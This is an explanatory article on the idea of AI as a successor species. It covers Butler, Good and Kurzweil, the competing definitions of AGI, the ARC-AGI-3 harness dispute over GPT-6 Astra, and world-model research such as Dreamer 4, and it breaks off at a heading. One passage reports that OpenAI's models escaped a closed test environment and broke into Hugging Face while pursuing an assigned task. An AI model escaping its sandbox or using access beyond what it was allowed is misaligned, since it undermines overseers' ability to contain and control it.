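# AI as the next cognitive species: AGI, recursive self-improvement and automated discovery

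## What the narrative claims and where it came from

The "next cognitive species" narrative is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake human intelligence, take over the work of building better AI, do scientific research faster than people can, and so open a new stage of history. Many leaders of AI companies hold most of this view. A few go further and describe AI as a new species or something close to one.

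The phrase covers a family of claims with no founding text or single author, and people who use nearly the same words mean different things by them. Uribe-Etxebarria (2024) opened *AGI, the new intelligent species*, an essay on the website of the company Sherpa.ai, with Neanderthals meeting *Homo sapiens* some 50,000 years ago, implying that present-day humans are in the Neanderthals' place. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has spoken of a "digital species". A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *AI systems are being taught to master the game of humans*, who wrote the short book *Arrival Mind* (2020), tried to frighten people by comparing AI to an alien species already on its way to Earth. An opinion piece in Fair Observer quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describing one camp that expects AI models simply to follow instructions and another that sees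 a new species bound to take over. He said his own intuition lies "somewhere in the middle", since making these systems is more like growing an organism than writing a program.

### Six claims

Taken apart, the view contains six claims.

1. AI reaches general ability. It matches humans across most cognitive tasks, which is the usual rough meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then far exceeds the best of them in essentially all such tasks, which is superintelligence.
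2. AI models the world and does not merely imitate text. It has a world model, an internal model that predicts how its surroundings will change, especially in response to an action.
3. AI improves its own successors. It helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. This loop is recursive self-improvement.
4. AI makes discoveries in science and mathematics faster than people can.
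5. All this changes civilisation as much as any earlier transition did, the Industrial Revolution included.
6. The result is better understood as a new kind of being than as a tool.

The claims depend on one another to different degrees. General ability probably requires a world model, at least for work that goes beyond text. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, holds this view. Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* that Hassabis thinks "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world" and that planning in images, as humans sometimes do, will almost certainly be part of it. Self-improvement requires less than general ability, because a system that could only do AI research, but did it very well, would be enough to start the loop.

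An AI system can make discoveries without improving itself. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that found more efficient sorting algorithms, which programmers now use. Self-improvement would make discovery accelerate. Whether society then changes depends partly on what happens outside the labs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that companies would have to redesign their workflows and governments would have to build expertise, so even a very fast advance in the labs might reach daily life slowly.

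The species claim differs from the other five, which could all be true of an extremely powerful tool. A proof of a hard theorem is good evidence about discovery, but it is almost no evidence about whether the system that produced it has aims of its own.

A person can find each of the six claims likely and still have good reason to doubt the view as a whole. If they give the first claim a probability of 80 percent, and each later claim 80 percent given that all the earlier ones hold, the probability that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent.

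### From Butler to Kurzweil

The species claim is by far the oldest of the six. The English writer Samuel Butler obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on evolution and machinery in the nineteenth century, he first published an anonymous dialogue about Darwin's theory in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He followed it on 13 June 1863 with a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the pseudonym Cellarius.

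Butler proposed that machines form a new kingdom of life, which had grown out of the animal kingdom as animals had out of plants. He argued that usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" as rulers of the earth. Humans would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live comfortably. It is hard to tell how far Butler was joking. He ended by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

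Butler's letter differs from every later version on speed and reproduction. He expected the change to take "ages". He noted that machines already helped to make machines, but he thought they would depend on people to continue their species until they developed reproductive organs, which he could hardly imagine.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He thought people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the prediction in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments.

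The statistician Irving John Good proposed that machines, rather than people, could design new machines. An early version of his argument (Good, 1962) starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard and cannot even play draughts. If engineers could build that, he argued, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton "and better" for a little more. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good predicted an "explosive development in science" at this stage, so his account linked machine self-improvement to scientific discovery.

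The famous statement came a few years later. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many later writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to outdo by far even the cleverest person in "all the intellectual activities" that people engage in. The argument then runs as follows:

- Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
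- So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
- There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
- So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

This argument proves less than people usually take from it, though an article in Gizmodo calls it "a simple and elegant proof". The second step follows from the definition, but the third does not, because an explosion depends on how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to build, and the definition specifies neither. In both versions, Good used the word "unquestionably" for this third step, which is the one that most needs an argument.

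Good also wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is easily left out when he is quoted. For example, the organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the passage just before it. Yet Good was not pessimistic about the project. He began his paper by stating that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

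Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revived the biological side of the narrative in *Mind Children* (1988). He extrapolated the falling cost of computing to estimate when machines would match the processing power of a human brain, and he regarded the robots that would follow as humanity's offspring. He was content for them to succeed humans, a prospect Butler had treated with mock horror.

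Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion in *The coming technological singularity* (1993). People now use the word loosely, but its core meaning is a point after which machine-driven change outpaces human understanding or control. Vinge thought that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are "the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Vinge was the first in this line of writers to base the species claim on the intelligence explosion, arguing that the machine stops being a tool because its intelligence so far exceeds that of its makers. His comparison assumes that superior intelligence brings independent purposes with it, whereas Good defined the machine only by its ability.

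The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil added dates to the narrative and brought it to a large readership. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an acceleration that would end with humans and computers essentially merging around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The merger departs from Butler and Vinge, because if people merge with the machines, it is no longer clear that a separate species has replaced them.

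### The machines that revived the idea

The systems behind the present revival are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Training sets the numbers. Software gives the network a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next fragment, and adjusts each number slightly to make that fragment more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

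Part of this later training is reinforcement learning, which uses scores instead of examples to copy. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scientific American illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned by playing itself millions of times, without any human games, and within days it could defeat earlier versions that had beaten the world's best players. The case shows how far reinforcement learning can go when a game has exact rules and a clear winner. It is weaker as an illustration of Good's idea, because AlphaGo Zero got better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs, and the learning procedure that people had written for it never changed.

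An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads before writing the next command. Developers call the surrounding software a harness. In May 2026 Google demonstrated a harness, Antigravity 2.0, that built an operating system for less than $1,000. Albergotti reckons the job would once have taken teams of engineers months.

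Executives talk about curves because of compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei wrote that "scaling laws", backed by over a decade of evidence, predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power grows. The technical literature uses the term more narrowly, for fitted curves on which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises. Each equal proportional cut in the error requires multiplying the compute again. Applying these curves to "general cognitive capabilities" requires a further inference, and a steady pace over time requires someone to keep multiplying the compute.

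### The singularity as company language

Amodei prefers "the AI exponential" to "the singularity", and the difference matters because an exponential is a trend, which can break. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if the exponential continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. The June essay narrowed the forecast, saying that one or two more years of scaling would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In February he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, which is a considerable margin for a forecast measured in years.

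Other leaders used the older word "singularity". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, announced in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity", and in July he wrote that "We are in the Singularity".

Hassabis was more careful but less clear. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by telling the audience that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported his view that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. In June, at an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. His predictions about AGI's timing and impact could turn out false, but it is difficult to see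 how the foothills remark could if the singularity is simply the present era.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return. As Fortune (2025) explained, "takeoff" is the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and the word "gentle" put Altman among those who expect a slow one. He made clear that he did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement. On the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, he said more directly, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported that he also said AI had advanced along an exponential curve with no single defining moment.

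A gradual singularity is harder to check than Kurzweil's. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that when the change happens while daily life still feels normal, people can treat each new capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

Altman's interview appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the escape met only part of the definition of a singularity, which also requires an AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. He saw neither, because the models were pursuing a task that humans had assigned and OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, also rejected Altman's claim.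 Jackson's criteria test the species claim, so someone who uses "singularity" to mean only that progress has become very fast could accept his answer and keep using the word.

Axios reported in August that the industry had not yet fully automated AI self-improvement. Humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Investors had nonetheless given Recursive Superintelligence, a company led by Richard Socher, hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, which plans to apply its automated research system first to its own AI architectures. This plan resembles Good's 1962 proposal to teach a machine how it is built and then ask it to design a better one.

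## What AGI means and whether it has been reached

Some industry leaders now suggest that AI has already reached general ability. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Without one, nobody can check the claim, because definitions of AGI differ so much that Astra can easily satisfy one and fall well short of another.

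### Definitions by what a system achieves

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In principle, someone could apply this definition without a theory of intelligence, by listing the work that people pay for and comparing the system with the people who do it. But the definition is hard to meet. "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to check each step. The charter also doesn't limit "work" to what people do at a computer, so read literally, it includes nursing and plumbing.

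OpenAI's GDPval test bears on part of this, since it compares a model's output with that of professionals on tasks from a range of paid occupations. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. The company did report 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures count completed test tasks and don't show that Astra outperforms people at most of their jobs. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. On the published evidence, she is right that OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the definition of AGI in its charter.

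Amodei avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, such as a keyboard, a browser and video calls, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei's definition therefore depends partly on computing capacity, and an equally clever model that was too expensive to run in such numbers would not meet it. In June 2026 he still placed such a system in the future, so he evidently did not think any existing model qualified.

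Hassabis proposes testing originality by training a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Astra cannot take this test because its training data already covers relativity. A lab would have to train a separate model on the much smaller stock of older text and make sure it contained nothing written later. An obvious objection is that almost no human would pass. Hassabis regards the brain as the only proof that general intelligence is possible, and he wants AGI to cover what brains have done at their best. That standard is coherent, but it is much higher than matching an ordinary person.

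### Breadth and depth

Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, tried in 2023 to replace the yes-or-no question with a grid. One axis is generality: a system is either narrow or general. The other is performance, which they measured against people:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the top 10 percent of skilled adults.
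- Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1 percent.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A chess program can therefore be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot can be general but mediocre. The researchers put the ChatGPT of 2023 under "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports the same work as placing current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI. This is an easy mistake to make, because a model can write a competent short essay and still be at the emerging level on most other tasks. To place Astra on the grid, someone would have to choose a broad set of tasks, which the 2023 paper did not supply, and find out how skilled adults perform on each.

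The writer Robin Sloan thinks that breadth alone settles the matter. He argued that "general" is the key word in AGI, and that people built AlphaGo and every other landmark system for a particular purpose, whereas they can put a language model to an enormous range of uses. He concluded that "generality has been achieved", in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in January, eight months before Astra. He has a good point, and such breadth would have seemed odd in 2015. But he has shown only that language models reach the lowest general level on DeepMind's grid. A sceptic could accept all his facts and reply that people who worry about AGI, or invest in it, have something more competent in mind.

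### Comparing a model with a human mind

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results by finding which tests the same people tend to do well on. The researchers took ten broad abilities from the theory, made each worth up to 10 points, and adapted human tests for AI. A total of 100 would signify AGI.

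| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The column for GPT-5 shows what researchers call a "jagged" profile. The model earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which the tests measure with tasks such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. In people, abilities tend to go together, so an employer who meets a good mathematician can safely assume she will remember the meeting tomorrow. That assumption fails for a language model because its strengths depend on its training data, and the numbers adjusted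 during training stay fixed afterwards, so it learns nothing lasting from a conversation. An impressive result in one field is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person.

Developers work around these gaps by feeding a model very long documents in place of memory and attaching a search engine because the model's recall of facts is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. That may be too harsh, since people also rely on notebooks and libraries, but people would still remember some things without them.

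The single total deserves less trust than the profile. A model with full marks everywhere except memory storage, where it scored zero, would total 90 but have what the researchers call a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the arithmetic mean behind the total and proposes an alternative. The choice of mean can greatly change the result. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the psychological theory, which predates the AI debate, from the decisions on weighting and certification, which people made for this purpose and should justify.

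The standard also requires more than a degree. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, so many graduates would presumably fall short. The published profile stops at GPT-5, and AGI Society notes that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence remain untested on Astra.

### A definition without humans

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a fly or a program. They started from an informal idea, that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned it into a formula:

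Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
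- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the facts. In Legg and Hutter's example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complex formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An intelligent agent should expect simple patterns, so the measure gives simple environments more weight.

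Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and weight 1/8, and a more complex one with K = 5 and weight 1/32. Agent X earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, while agent Y earns 0.5 and 1.0.

- X scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.106.
- Y scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094.

X scores higher, although Y has the better unweighted average (0.75 versus 0.5). Y's perfect result in the complex environment does not make up for its mediocre result in the simple one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, likewise has very low universal intelligence because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere.

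Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds. People may also find a task hard even if a short program can specify it.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, for Astra or for a human, because there is no general method for finding K. If a programmer finds a 500-bit program that describes an environment, K is at most 500. To show that it is exactly 500, she must rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which will eventually stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists the inability to compute K as a major limitation of the definition. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a version that researchers can run, since the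 original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The value of K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes K by only a small constant, but even a small constant can matter when it is in the exponent. If another language swapped the two complexities in the example, the ranking would reverse, with X scoring 0.05 and Y 0.141. The formula is a clear definition of what general ability could mean, but we cannot use it to determine whether a particular company has built it.

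### Learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. ARC Prize, the non-profit he co-founded, applies this idea to AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

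The organisation tries to design tests in which prior knowledge helps little. In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

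The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions for each level among those who finished it. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, so an ordinary person would not necessarily score 100%, although people often infer this from ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

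Models improved quickly. On the official setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. Astra scored 62.7% on the same setup in September. With a different setup, it scored 99.9%.

### Why one model has two scores

The difference lies in the harness, the software around the model. A model keeps nothing from one move of a game to the next, so the harness determines what the model can read before each action. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chose to write and discards the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own products. It preserves the reasoning, and when the record grows too long, it compresses older material instead of dropping it.

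The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, against 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action and its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the record. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later supported this complaint.

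There is a good case for treating 99.9% as the true score. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and a person who forgot all her reasoning after each move would play badly too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize describes the adapter as improving memory and doesn't mention specially tuned prompts. However, the Standard harness is the same for every company's model and supplies everything a player needs to solve each game. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions by writing good notes. So 62.7% is the figure to use for comparing models, while 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do as a product.

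Comparing scores across the two harnesses is wrong. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score. The Strands Agents developers, who make an open-source harness, claim that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their software. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, Opus 5 can also finish the games, despite scoring less than half as much as Astra on the Standard harness, and a score near 100% is little evidence of anything particular to Astra.

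Neither harness fills the largest gap in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile. A compressed record helps the model within a game but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Forrester, a consultancy, makes the same point in its post *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which says the learning "dies with the run".

### Huang, ARC Prize and Marcus

Huang's post was partly about Nvidia's own products. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, and *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (TNW, 2026) reports that he promised many more. According to TechSpot (2026), this was his second declaration of AGI that year, and the first cited the popularity of AI agents. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but he offered nothing that anyone could test.

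ARC Prize had Astra's test results and wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", though it called Astra "a noticeable step-function change". It conceded that it had been wrong to expect people to stay more efficient than models even after models learned to finish its games. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize had also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

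The reasoning is sound, though it may look like moving the goalposts. A system that cannot learn a simple game lacks a skill that humans have, so failure is strong evidence against AGI. Success shows only that the system can learn games of this kind, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, answered Huang within hours. In Forrester's account, he said that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over "a scientific question by corporate fiat". He is plainly right about this. Marcus had already made a broader objection before Astra, arguing in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. ARC-AGI-3 weakens this objection somewhat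 because it is designed to reward flexibility with unfamiliar problems, but it does not remove the objection, since grid games are still very different from tasks in an office or a kitchen.

Marcus also pointed to ten tasks that he had set out with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that a system that managed at least eight would give strong evidence of generality. This part of his case is weaker, because the list includes writing books of Pulitzer quality and making discoveries of Nobel quality, which very few people could do even once. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and notes that Marcus had already helped to develop a more modest definition, in *A Definition of AGI*, which he co-authored. That definition would have given him a stronger argument against Huang, because it requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and AI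 still fell well short of it in 2025.

Forrester's own verdict is that AGI has arrived but is "barely competent". This seems to conflict with its definition of AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains, because Forrester places Astra at the first stage of AGI, in which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision.

In his first reaction to Astra, which the forum user gleem quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus noted that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, was more sceptical. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, given how uneven earlier models were. Such failures would count against any claim that Astra matches people on all tasks, however many hard problems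 it solves.

AGI has arrived in Sloan's sense, which requires only breadth. OpenAI has not published evidence that AGI has arrived as its own charter defines it, although it is the company that would most like to show this.

### Declarations since October

People began debating whether superintelligence had arrived before they had agreed on whether AGI had. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post did not name a model or give specific evidence.

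Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots cannot match an eight-year-old. Driving is the better example because it requires little dexterity but a good deal of perception and judgement, whereas a robot could be highly intelligent and still clumsy. Driving also tests learning efficiency in Chollet's sense, though the teenagers start with 17 years of experience of the physical world.

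The November results do not pass Hassabis's test either. Einstein had to find the right question as well as the answer, but in this case Bernhard Riemann had already posed the question, and mathematicians had agreed for well over a century that it was worth answering. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), an enthusiastic account of that month's discoveries, says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

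Legg, whose formula had left humans out of the definition, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent after these results, according to Inc. Russia, which implies that he does not think it has been reached yet. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that in December Altman promised that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. By Sloan's standard, AGI had already been reached before any such model. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, the model might still fall short, because it might not be able to remember a conversation from the day before.

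## World models: how a system learns to predict its surroundings

A learner driver knows roughly what will happen if she brakes too late, so she doesn't need to try it. A world model lets an AI system foresee the results of its actions in the same way. A system that plans with one has three working parts:

- An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a state, a compact list of numbers that describes the situation.
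- A transition model takes a state and an action and gives the probability of each possible next state. Researchers write this as p(next state | state, action), where the vertical bar means "given".
- A planner uses the transition model to imagine where different actions would lead, and picks the action with the best imagined result.

Suppose a robot has to push a cup onto a mark near the edge of a table, and the cup is now short of the mark. Its transition model gives these probabilities:

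| Action | Cup on the mark | Cup still short | Cup on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hard push | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the robot has time for only one push, it should push hard, because a hard push succeeds 70 percent of the time and a gentle one 60 percent. If it has time for two, the planner must also consider where the first push leaves the cup. Starting with a hard push still gives a 70 percent chance of success, because a failed hard push knocks the cup to the floor and the robot can't try again. If a gentle push fails, the robot can still try a hard one, so starting gently gives a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 chance of success. The robot can therefore work out, without dropping any cups, that it should start with a gentle push.

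In practice the transition model is a neural network, because nobody could fill in a table for every possible camera image. Its errors accumulate. If each predicted step is right 95 percent of the time and one wrong step makes every later step wrong, a 20-step sequence is entirely right only about 36 percent of the time. Dreamer, JEPA and Genie, three prominent lines of work, differ in what they predict and how they use the predictions.

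### Dreamer: practising in an imagined game

Dreamer does most of its training before it has to act, using reinforcement learning inside the transition model to improve a policy, the rule that picks actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested Dreamer 4 on Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and craft in a landscape of blocks. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

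The researchers never let Dreamer 4 practise in the game itself. They gave it 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors and trained it in three phases:

1. One network learns to compress each video frame. A second learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The system learns to imitate the players and to predict when they will complete a task, such as crafting a tool.
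3. Starting from recorded moments, the system imagines what happens next. Reinforcement learning then makes actions more likely if they lead to more predicted reward than expected.

The third phase only works if the world model predicts failure accurately. A network given the agent's task as input might predict that an agent looking for diamonds will find them, simply because players in the recordings often did. Hafner and colleagues therefore withheld the current task from the part of the network that predicts the future. They also trained its predictions on ordinary stretches of play, excluding the batch they had selected for its successes.

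Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of 1,000 hour-long Minecraft episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent, or about seven episodes. It was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, although earlier agents, including Dreamer 3, had learned to do so by practising in the game. The researchers gave Dreamer 4 a fixed series of intermediate tasks, so it did not have to work out the steps to a diamond by itself.

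Dreamer 4's world model did better than its agent. A person playing inside the game generated by the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 of 16 in Oasis, the best rival model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill the scene with structures the player had never built. Dreamer 4's memory is still short, at 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

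For their most promising result, Hafner and colleagues repeated the training with the players' actions attached to only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. On one measure of image accuracy, this closed 85 percent of the gap between having no action records and having all of them, and on another it closed the whole gap. The internet has a lot of video but very few records of the muscle movements or button presses that produced it, so a method that needs few such records could learn from far more than Minecraft.

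### JEPA: predicting features instead of pixels

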